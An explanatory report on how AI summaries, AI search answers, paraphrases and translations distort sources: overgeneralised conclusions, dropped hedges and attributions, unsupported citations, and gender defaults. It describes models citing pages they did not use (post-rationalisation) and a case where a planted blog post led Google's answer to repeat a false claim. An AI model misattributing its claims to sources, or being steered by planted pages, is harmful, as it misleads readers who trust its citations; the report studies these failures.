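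The study began in January 2024 with four widely used models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The researchers added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, DeepSeek, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. Two experts marked whether each text contained a broad conclusion, meaning a claim about a whole category, a result in the present tense or a piece of advice. A third person, who didn't know where the texts came from, marked 100 of them. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

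Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts, but the difference varied widely by model. For LLaMA 3.3 70B the odds were 39 times as high, while summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Of all the abstracts, 54% already had broad conclusions, compared with only 20% of the medical ones, so the models had more opportunity to broaden conclusions when summarizing medical abstracts.

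The researchers also varied the instructions. In one version they just asked for a summary, in another they told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and in a third they told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table gives the share of 100 medical abstracts for which the summary had a broad conclusion and the original did not.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
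|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made DeepSeek's summaries much worse by this measure and Claude's somewhat better. Across all the models, the odds roughly doubled, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.26, so the true effect could be small or large. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the effect resembles what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but it is hard to see how this would explain Claude's improvement.

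A lower "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token, did help. At 0, where the model nearly always chooses the most likely token, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, but the trend was uneven. Broad conclusions were 31 percentage points more common in LLaMA 2's summaries of the medical abstracts than in the originals, and 69 points more common in LLaMA 3.3's. For OpenAI's models, the gap rose from 30 points for GPT-4 Turbo to 45 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 21 for ChatGPT-4.5. One possible reason for the increases, which the study didn't test, is that people who rate answers during training prefer confident statements that apply widely.

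These rates are consistent with Vectara's much lower ones. HHEM checks for statements that the source doesn't support on an ordinary reading, and many of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted would pass this check. These small changes can matter a great deal in medicine, where "patients in this trial" and "patients" may be very different groups.

### How people compare

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with specialists' summaries of the same articles, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries.

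Even with an odds ratio of 4.85, broad conclusions may have been much less than five times as common in the AI summaries as in the human ones. If 20% of the human summaries had contained one, the odds would have been 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4.85 gives about 1.2 to 1, or 55% of the AI summaries, which is less than three times as many. That is still a big gap, but the specialists were writing for other doctors and had little reason to exaggerate. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press offices, which want attention for their universities, may broaden findings more often. The comparison also left out the Claude models, which stayed closest to the abstracts.

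Human summaries look much worse in the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues used. About three-quarters of the journalists' one-sentence summaries in their sample contained something that the article did not support. Few of these additions were mistakes in the usual sense. The summaries were the articles' own opening sentences, and a reporter who has given someone's full name or the year in the opening has no need to repeat it below. The collection removes the opening and treats the rest as the source, so details that appear only in the opening count as unsupported. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) notes that models trained on human summaries with unsupported additions learn to make such additions too.

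So there is no single human error rate to compare with the models' rates. A specialist summarising a trial for colleagues and a reporter writing an opening sentence are doing different jobs, and neither was writing to meet the standard in Vectara's test.

### Apple's summaries of news alerts

The best-known failures in a live product involved some of the shortest summaries in use. In late 2024 Apple introduced a feature that condenses several iPhone alerts from one app into a line or two. In December a summary of BBC News alerts began with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. The other two items in the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC complained to Apple.

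A month earlier, a summary of *New York Times* alerts had read "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister. In January 2025 another summary of BBC alerts described Luke Littler as the world darts champion when he had only won his semi-final. He won the final that evening, but the alert had not supported the claim.

Headlines are hard to shorten because their writers have already cut almost everything they can. Removing "warrant" from a headline about an arrest warrant turns it into a headline about an arrest. A phone may also combine alerts about unrelated stories, which can introduce more errors, as merging sources does in longer answers. A reader of a ten-claim summary with one error still learns nine correct things, but someone who glances at a notification may read only one claim and, if it is wrong, have nothing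 to compare it with.

These summaries appeared under the publisher's name and icon, and only a small symbol showed that Apple's software had written them. A reader could easily blame the BBC for a sentence that nobody there had written or seen. Apple first promised clearer labelling. Later in January 2025, it turned the feature off for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. It brought news summaries back as an optional feature in iOS 26 in September 2025, with a warning that summarising may change the meaning of the original headline.

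## What is added when one answer is written from many retrieved pages?

An iPhone that summarizes three news alerts already has its sources, and they are short. An AI search engine has to find its sources first, and it may draw on a dozen pages written independently of each other. It can therefore make mistakes before it starts writing, and its answer can connect facts that no author connected.

### From a question to a cited answer

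The earlier question was whether someone can still borrow books at Mill Lane library in July. A typical system answers it in six steps, though products differ and providers publish few details.

| Step | What happens with the library question | Selecting or writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the query | A model turns the question into searches such as "Mill Lane library closure date" | Writing, but the reader doesn't see it |
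| Retrieving | Search software collects passages that match | Selecting |
| Ranking | A second program puts the most relevant passages first | Selecting |
| Choosing passages | The best few go into the language model's input | Selecting |
| Writing | The model produces "No. Mill Lane closes in June. The nearest branch is Station Road." | Writing |
| Attaching citations | The model, or another program, links each sentence to a page | Both |

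The rewritten query can determine the answer. A search for "Mill Lane library closure date" will probably bring up the council's vote, while "Mill Lane library opening hours" might bring up an old page that lists the library as open every weekday.

When a system cites a page for a sentence, it selects the page but also adds the claim that the page supports the sentence, which nobody who wrote the page has said.

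In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues describe a system of this kind that does not rewrite queries. They split Wikipedia into passages of about 100 tokens. For each question, a word-matching program retrieved 30 passages, a second program reordered them, and the top five went to Command R+, a model Cohere built for such work. The model predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, then wrote the answer once without citations and once with them. Other systems write the whole answer first, then look for supporting pages.

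The sources cited in Google's AI Overviews differ a good deal from the search results listed below them, although Google describes them as "top web results". Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in *Does the Citation Matter?*, for which they put health questions to Google in September 2026. The Overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results, and relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on government services and teaching hospitals. It is unclear whether Google's choices are worse overall. In the health audit, the cited pages scored slightly lower on four of six quality criteria, but Xu and colleagues, who rated whole domains on mostly non-medical topics, found the cited ones more credible than the rest of the page.

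Selecting the wrong source can make an answer wrong even if the model copies that source accurately. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, gives an example. Asked about bird flu in 2025, Microsoft's Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006.

People can also plant pages for the system to find. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post that put him at the top of a list of hot-dog-eating tech journalists, based on a contest that never took place. A day later, Google's answer faithfully repeated the false claim that he ranked first, according to a *New York Times* article that the Miami Herald republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026).

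### Statements that no page contains

Suppose the search also brings up a page about another Mill Lane library, in a different town, which has asbestos in its roof. The system might then write, "Mill Lane library, which has asbestos in its roof, closes in June." A page supports each half of the sentence, but no library fits the whole description. The model chooses each word using all the passages together, and here both libraries have the same name. A checker who splits the sentence into two claims could find support for both and miss the error. Google's Overviews seem to have made this kind of mistake in a case that reached a Munich court. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that they tied two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies.

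A system can also merge reports from different stages of the same story. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the EBU study, noted that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" was one of the most troublesome questions. The death toll had risen between reports, so an old figure and a new one could both have a genuine source.

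Other additions come from the model's training. When Yle asked ChatGPT in late May 2025 who the Pope was, it named Francis, who had died in April. It added that he was elected in March 2013 and was the first Jesuit Pope, citing Wikipedia's article about Yle, which mentions neither fact. Both facts are correct, so the model had probably learned them in training, and the outdated claim may well have come from there too. A reader can't tell from the answer which sentences came from training.

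It is also often hard to tell from outside where an added claim came from. In the health audit, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the Overview included advice to keep the child awake. None of the cited pages contained this advice. It could have come from training or from a page that Google retrieved but didn't cite.

The system inferred the "No" in the library answer, by contrast, from two facts, that the library closes in June and that July is after June. People use these systems partly because they draw such conclusions. But a conclusion from several pages holds only if the pages describe the same thing at the same time. If the council postponed the closure in May and the system has only the April article, "No" follows from the article but is wrong. A system can also draw a conclusion that the facts never supported. When asked whether Elon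 Musk had made a Nazi salute, Copilot discussed the controversy and Musk's resignation as an adviser to President Trump in a way that implied one had led to the other. It attributed this to the German broadcaster ZDF, but the page it cited was a photo gallery that didn't address the question.

The model's additions can also improve an answer. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested AI systems and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on. The AI summaries above search results did worse. When a chatbot rejects a false story, it departs from what some of its sources say, and most readers would want it to.

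### Supporting a sentence and causing it

A citation may point to a page that supports a sentence even though the model didn't use that page. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. They call this *post-rationalisation*. They consider a citation faithful only if the page was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

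Conversely, an AI can base a sentence on a page that doesn't support it. Google's Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items", and cited a White House page. According to that page, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Gemini probably based its sentence on a misreading of the page.

Who is responsible for a false sentence depends on where it came from. If it came from the model's training, or from a misreading of the cited page, whoever wrote that page is not responsible for it, even though the answer links there.

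One way to find the cause is to take passages away and see what changes. The simplest version is to have the model write the answer again without a given page. But its wording can change for other reasons, which makes the two answers hard to compare. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid this by keeping the original answer and recalculating how probable it is. Their method has three steps:

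1. Remove a random set of sentences from the model's input, on average about half of them.
2. Calculate the probability *p* that the model would write the same statement from what is left.
3. Repeat this with other random sets, then fit a formula that predicts *p* from which sentences were present.

If v₁ is 1 when the first sentence is present and 0 when it is missing, and so on for all *d* sentences, the formula is

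log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here b is a constant, and each weight w measures how much a sentence contributed. Suppose the statement "Mill Lane closes in June" has a probability of 0.9 whenever the reporter's sentence about the vote is present and 0.2 whenever it is missing. The left side is then 2.2 with the sentence and −1.4 without it, so that sentence gets a weight of 3.6 and all the others get zero. If every weight is close to zero, the statement probably came from the model's training.

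Removing one sentence at a time is simpler but fails when two pages report the same fact, because either one keeps the probability high. With random sets, some runs lack both. The method also needs fewer runs because it assumes that only a few sentences matter for any statement. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this method on two small open models. An outside auditor can't use it on Google, because it requires control over the model's input and access to its output probabilities.

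Wallat and colleagues instead added text. They asked Command R+ a question, copied a few words of its answer into a passage that it had not cited for those words, and asked again. The model then cited the passage for those words in 57% of cases if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the answer already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was random.

These numbers need a control, which Khan and Bhuyan (2026) provided in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A passage that the answer already cites may well be cited again without any planted words. In their rerun this happened every time, so a raw count like the 55% is weak evidence that the planted words had an effect. Relevant but uncited passages don't have this problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested them on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of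 claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages.

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its input. Three other models, which developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers, did no better than Qwen, and one did slightly worse.

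These percentages don't measure how often ordinary citations are misleading. The model may have taken its information about Ledger from the right article and gone wrong only in choosing what to cite. Once the altered passage contains the words, citing it is arguably reasonable for a model told to use only the passages provided. But the experiments do suggest that models choose citations partly by matching words. A reader who opens a link chosen this way will find familiar wording, which would reassure her.

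### Audits of search and news answers

Audits of real products measure whether cited pages support an answer, since outsiders can't measure which pages caused the system to write it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check answers from four early systems: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. A system that cites rarely but carefully can have accurate citations and still leave many of its sentences unsupported. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations, at 89.5%, but they fully supported only 58.7% of its sentences. These figures describe the products in early 2023.

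In the EBU study of AI answers about news, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, between late May and early June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, and at least a minor problem in 81%.

Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. This category includes claims that the cited page doesn't support and answers without any sources. Accuracy problems followed at 20%, and missing context at 14%. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while none of the others exceeded 24%. All four had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers, so Gemini's facts were about as reliable as its competitors' even though its sourcing was far worse.

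Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems in those quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave three quotations. Two appeared in none of the cited sources. The third quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", where the BBC had reported "can't afford to have savage pay cuts".

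The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since they compete with these products for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also began each question with a request to use their own material where possible. Ordinary users don't do this, and it may have made sourcing harder. But the BBC's journalists found significant issues in 37% of answers, down from 51% in a similar BBC test six months earlier, even though the earlier test had used paid versions of some assistants.

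In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still used the 2025 figures. ChatGPT and Gemini have since moved to newer models, so the percentages describe the mid-2025 versions.

More recently, the start-up Oumi studied Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times*. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, including detectors of unsupported claims. Its results look hard to reconcile with those of the two academic audits.

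| Audit | Searches | What the checker compared | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | 4,326 factual questions with known answers | Each claim with the passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending searches, about half on sport | Each claim with the full text of all the pages the Overview cited | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | 3,611 health questions, many of them long | Each cited statement with the pages cited for it | About 57% of cited statements |

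Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the studies counted as support. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any of the cited pages backed it, and an Overview cited eight pages on average. Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for each statement. Oumi used only the linked passages, so it may have missed support elsewhere on the page. Zhang and colleagues' test of medical answers showed how much this can matter.

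The three checkers, all AI models, also differed. The one in the health audit was harsher than people. The figure before correction was 47%, and the corrected figure has a wide margin, from 45% to 69%. The checker that Xu and colleagues used agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 claims and was too lenient on the other two. But their program couldn't read posts on Facebook, YouTube and other social media, so some of the claims it marked as missing may have come from there.

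So it is plausible that roughly nine in ten claims in an ordinary Overview appear somewhere in its sources, and that far fewer appear on the linked page. Overviews in Xu and colleagues' sample made about 13 claims each, so if the unsupported ones were spread at random rather than clustered, 78% of Overviews would contain at least one. Most of the unsupported claims were additions. Of all claims, 7.0% appeared in none of the pages, while the pages contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. For example, one Overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, while its source described a loop around it.

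The health audit also found that a fifth of all the statements in the Overviews were factual claims without any citation. The 57% figure does not include these claims. Overviews were more likely to cite nothing when the question was long, complex or risky.

Oumi also compared two generations of Google's model. With Gemini 2 in October 2025, 85% of the Overviews were correct, and with Gemini 3 in February 2026, 91% were. But the share of correct answers that the links didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, so the share of all Overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. Google objected that the test questions contain errors and don't resemble what people search for. Those are reasonable objections to the absolute figures, but they don't explain the change, because Oumi used the same questions both times.

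In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade each Overview for accuracy and completeness against criteria written by doctors. The grades had almost no correlation with how well the citations supported the text (0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. Perhaps the model that wrote the Overviews relied mostly on its training and the system found pages to match, as in Wallat and colleagues' example of Berlin. The sources could also have been poor or out of date, and the audit can't separate these explanations.

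### How often readers follow the links

Readers can use links to check an answer only if they open them. The Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults from March 2025 and published the results that July. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

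These figures alone don't prove that summaries reduce clicks, because Google shows them for particular kinds of questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. But in a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite, Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and users were no more satisfied with their searches.

People say they are more diligent than this. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and in the Reuters Institute's survey a third said they did so consistently. These figures are shares of people, while the 1% rate is a share of visits, and someone who ignores the links on a trivial question may well open them before taking a medicine. Still, at a rate of 1%, readers leave almost every sentence in an Overview unchecked.

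Opening the linked pages doesn't always settle whether an answer is right, either. One question in Oumi's test was what year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The Overview gave 1987 and linked to three pages: a Facebook post by his daughter that didn't mention the opening, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as a Jamaican newspaper reported the next day, but the Overview didn't link to that report.

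## What changes in paraphrase and translation?

A program that paraphrases or translates starts with one text and should keep everything in it, unlike a search engine, which has to find pages and decide which of their facts belong together. If the meaning changes, the cause is the system or, in translation, a target language that requires information the original left out, not a bad search or a shortage of space.

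### Losing "may" and "police said"

Suppose a newspaper reports, "Police said an arsonist may have started the fire at Mill Lane library." A program could reword this in several ways.

| Rewording | What changed |
|---|---|
| According to police, the fire at Mill Lane library was possibly arson. | Nothing that matters |
| Police believe an arsonist started the fire at Mill Lane library. | A possibility became a belief |
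| An arsonist may have started the fire at Mill Lane library. | The claim no longer comes from the police |
| An arsonist started the fire at Mill Lane library. | The claim became a plain fact |

All four versions are about the same event and share most of their words. But if the cause turns out to be faulty wiring, the newspaper's sentence is still true and the last one is false. Only the first version is a paraphrase in the strict sense, where each text entails the other.

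*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist described extra empty space behind the breastbone and named chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of the possible explanations. When Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence, it attributed the space to the disease without qualification. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the disease too soon.

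The researchers had five models reword 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each rewording with its original, without being told which was which, and judged which sounded more certain. Certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases, depending on the model, and in 24% to 38% of the radiology ones. Most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them.

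Many of these changes are probably slight, because the 129 people who judged a sample of the pairs agreed only weakly (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4 mini came closer to the average human opinion than a typical person did, so it is a reasonable judge of these changes even though people often disagree about them.

Larger models did not solve the problem. The table shows the share of rewordings in which certainty changed, with the share that became more certain in brackets. In the news task, the models reported a scientific finding as if for the *New York Times*.

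| Model | Radiology paraphrase | Science news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% (16.2%) | 46.1% (15.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.4% (17.4%) | 55.7% (31.7%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.6% (15.5%) | 69.5% (49.9%) |

Journalists also drop hedges. By the same test, 23.9% of their news versions of these findings differed from the original in certainty. That is well below the models' rates, but the journalists were writing full articles for real readers, while the models were rewording single sentences on request.

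The rates were lower in longer texts. When models reworded or summarised whole academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In complete radiology findings, only 2% to 5% of the claims changed in certainty. These figures are less reliable because Belem and colleagues have not checked their whole-document method against human judgments.

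When told to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty, the models still changed the certainty of 40.1% of the scientific paraphrases, down from 50.6%. The changes now went in both directions about equally, so they roughly cancelled out on average, but they could still mislead someone reading a single paraphrase. Having the models always pick the most likely next token made the distortion worse. Peters and Chin-Yee had found the opposite for broad conclusions in medical summaries, so a low temperature is not a dependable safeguard.

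Attributions also disappear, so that something "police said" becomes a plain fact. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three small models shorten 2,000 news articles to roughly half their length, then had other models check the summaries for lost attributions. On average, these judges found them in 44.9% of the summaries, but some were far stricter than others (the standard deviation was 24.5 points), so the figure is a rough guide. Cutting "police said" also helps shorten a summary, and a paraphrase doesn't need to be shorter.

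Models can also drop attribution when they answer questions about documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examines answers in which the model presented one person's concerns, quoted in a news article, as its own assertions. Some answers kept a vague phrase like "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way.

A model asked to fix a text's grammar can also change its conclusion. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is an argument for the other side. The models had also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have led them to change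 more than the grammar.

### Rewriting the rewrite

A text can pass through several models before it reaches a reader. One might polish a press release, another turn it into a news item, and a third translate the news item. Researchers have studied such chains with versions of the children's game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. In these versions, a model rewrites a text, then repeatedly rewrites its own output.

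Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, the original sentence was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, there was one slab, and the car was damaged rather than written off. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the fine had become compensation and an explosion had been added.

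French, German and Dutch preserved the facts much better than Thai or Chinese. Chains with several languages were the worst. In one, each round translated the text into French, Thai, Chinese and German, in some order, and then back into English. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, the original supported only about 5% of the claims in the resulting text. A low temperature and a stricter prompt both slowed the losses. At the lowest temperature, a French chain lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable.

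In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) ran single sentences through chains of 50 rounds, with each output becoming the next input. If a model always picks the likeliest token, the same input will normally produce the same output, so the chain loops once a sentence has come up twice. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also fell into a loop, but it had replaced "we" with "the story" in the first round and never restored it, which shows that a chain can become stable and still contain an error. When the models sampled less likely tokens as well, they kept producing new sentences for much longer.

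Other chains drift in a consistent direction. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran six models for 50 rounds on 20 texts, and measured toxicity (roughly, how rude a text is), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final = I + s × initial

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the whole process pulls every text's score towards the same value, I / (1 − s), called an attractor. The strength of the pull is 1 − s. In an invented example for toxicity, I is 0.01 and s is 0.05. After one run of the process, a text that starts at 0.8 ends at 0.05, and one that starts at 0.2 ends at 0.02. Further runs would bring both close to 0.01.

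In the experiment, toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. Positivity changed much less when models were told to rephrase without altering the meaning. The effect was weaker in rephrasing than in freer tasks, such as continuing a text or taking inspiration from it. Some models made texts shorter and others made them longer.

Repeated paraphrasing also changes how certain a text sounds, at least in medical text. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. In the scientific sentences, nearly all the change happened in the first round. In the radiology sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they affected 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. If each round had a 20% chance of strengthening any sentence not yet strengthened, 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) would have become more certain after five rounds, so some sentences are apparently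 less likely than others to lose their hedges.

The first few rounds are more informative about ordinary use than the long chains, because people don't translate a news story into Thai and back 100 times, and most of the long chains used models that were small even at the time. A single rewording can already cause much of the damage, and asking a model to reword the text again won't restore what it has dropped.

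### When the target language demands more

Translation may require details that the source leaves out, a problem that paraphrase within one language mostly avoids. In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson pointed out that languages differ more in what they require speakers to express than in what they can express. That is why the French version of the library story had to identify Councillor Brook as a man or a woman.

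Gender is only one such choice. A German translator of "Can you come on Tuesday?" has to decide whether the writer is on familiar terms with the reader, and if so whether "you" means one person or several. The Japanese sentence *hon o katta* means that somebody bought one or more books, but an English translation normally has to specify the buyer and whether there was more than one book.

A human translator can often find out Councillor Brook's gender by looking the councillor up or asking the reporter. With only the sentence, even a perfect translator would have to guess or use wording that doesn't specify gender. Language models usually guess that the person is a man. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on English sentences about people in various occupations, with "they" in place of "he" or "she". The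 models chose masculine forms 69% to 93% of the time in Italian, Spanish, French and German.

These models were fairly small, and three of them had been given extra training for translation by their developers. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) had found that such training weakens the masculine default. In the newer results, this held for two of the translation models, but the third, TowerPlus, chose masculine forms more often than the model it was built on. Larger systems also tend to choose masculine forms. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) found a systematic preference for them when GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Google Translate and others translated 1,827 sentences into Spanish and French from Basque, in which even the pronouns have no gender.

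A masculine default can be wrong no more often than a coin toss and still make most of its mistakes about women. Suppose half the people in the source texts are women and a model picks the masculine form 90% of the time, whoever the person is. It will be wrong about 90% of the women and 10% of the men, or half of everyone. A coin toss would also be wrong about half of everyone, but equally often about women and men.

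Murillo and colleagues compared the translations with employment statistics from the Basque Country, which gives a more realistic standard than an even split. A system that matched the statistics would guess right more often, because it would translate most nurses as women. But it would still add a fact about a particular nurse that the Basque author had left out. Spanish and French also use masculine forms for people in general, so readers may not take every masculine noun as a claim about someone's sex, though they almost certainly will when it refers to a named individual like Brook.

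### Errors, inventions and a chief minister's death

When the target language forces a choice and the source contains the answer, a wrong choice is an ordinary error. Manna and colleagues also gave the models pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun. In one pair, a cook makes soup for the housekeeper "because he helped clean the room", or because "she" did. In July 2026 ChatGPT translated both into Italian with *la governante*, a female housekeeper, which is right only for "she". TowerPlus, the best of the five models in the main test, got both sentences right for 64% of the pairs in Italian and 87% in Spanish. The sentences are artificial and deliberately tricky, so these rates are a weak guide to ordinary prose, but nothing in the target language forced the mistakes.

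To find the cause, the researchers then ranked the models' attention heads, which pass information along a text, by how strongly each one drew on the pronoun while the model was writing the gendered word. Switching off up to 20 of the highest-ranked heads made the models much worse at producing feminine forms where the sentence required them, but barely affected masculine forms. These models seem to write the masculine unless something in the sentence overrides it, which would explain why the default and many of the errors are both masculine.

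A model can also invent text, as it did with the explosion in the story about the lorry. The explosion wasn't a poor translation of any word in the original, and Thai grammar didn't require it. Such additions seem to be less common when a model rewords only one sentence, which is one reason Belem and colleagues mostly used single sentences.

A well-known recent translation failure came from an ordinary error, attributing a death to the wrong person. On 15 July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada on Facebook and Instagram mourning the actress B. Saroja Devi. In Meta's automatic English translation, it was Siddaramaiah who had "passed away", according to Capital Business' *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'* (2025).

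The chief minister's media adviser emailed Meta the next day. Siddaramaiah complained publicly that faulty translations were "distorting facts and misleading users" and were especially dangerous in official communication (quoted in The Week, *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue*, 2025). On 17 July Meta apologised and told the Press Trust of India that it had "fixed an issue that briefly caused this inaccurate Kannada translation".

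The false report appeared on Siddaramaiah's own accounts, much as Apple's summaries had appeared under the BBC's name. A reader who knows no Kannada can't check such a translation against the original, even with both on the screen. She might have suspected an error because the post announced the account owner's death, but she would have had no such reason to suspect a wrong date or a missing "not". MultiLingual's *Meta Apologizes After Faulty Translation Falsely Announces Indian Minister’s Death* also raises the concern that automatic translation is less reliable for languages like Kannada, where developers have less material to work with.

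### What translators mean by fidelity

Translators have argued for centuries about how to be faithful to the original. The American linguist Eugene Nida, who worked with Bible translators, distinguished two aims in *Toward a Science of Translating* (1964). Formal equivalence means staying as close as possible to the form and content of the original. Dynamic equivalence means trying to affect new readers as the original affected its first readers. When Paul tells the Romans to greet one another with a holy kiss, a formal translation keeps the kiss. Nida's example of dynamic equivalence was a version by J. B. Phillips in which they shake hands. A checker looking for unsupported statements would reject the handshake because the Greek text doesn't mention one, but Phillips was trying to be faithful to what the greeting meant.

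The two aims can also conflict over hedges. If a radiologist writes that an X-ray "cannot exclude" a fracture, a colleague may take this as routine caution, while a patient may take it as bad news. To give the patient the colleague's impression, a translator would have to change the wording, and might even make it sound more certain that nothing is broken. Belem and colleagues' test compares how certain two texts sound to the same judge, so the new wording would probably be scored as a distortion.

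The telephone experiments include the opposite case. A model that turns an abusive letter into a polite one may keep every claim. The new letter is then faithful by a check of its claims, but its reader won't learn how angry the writer was, and it is a bad translation by Nida's second standard.

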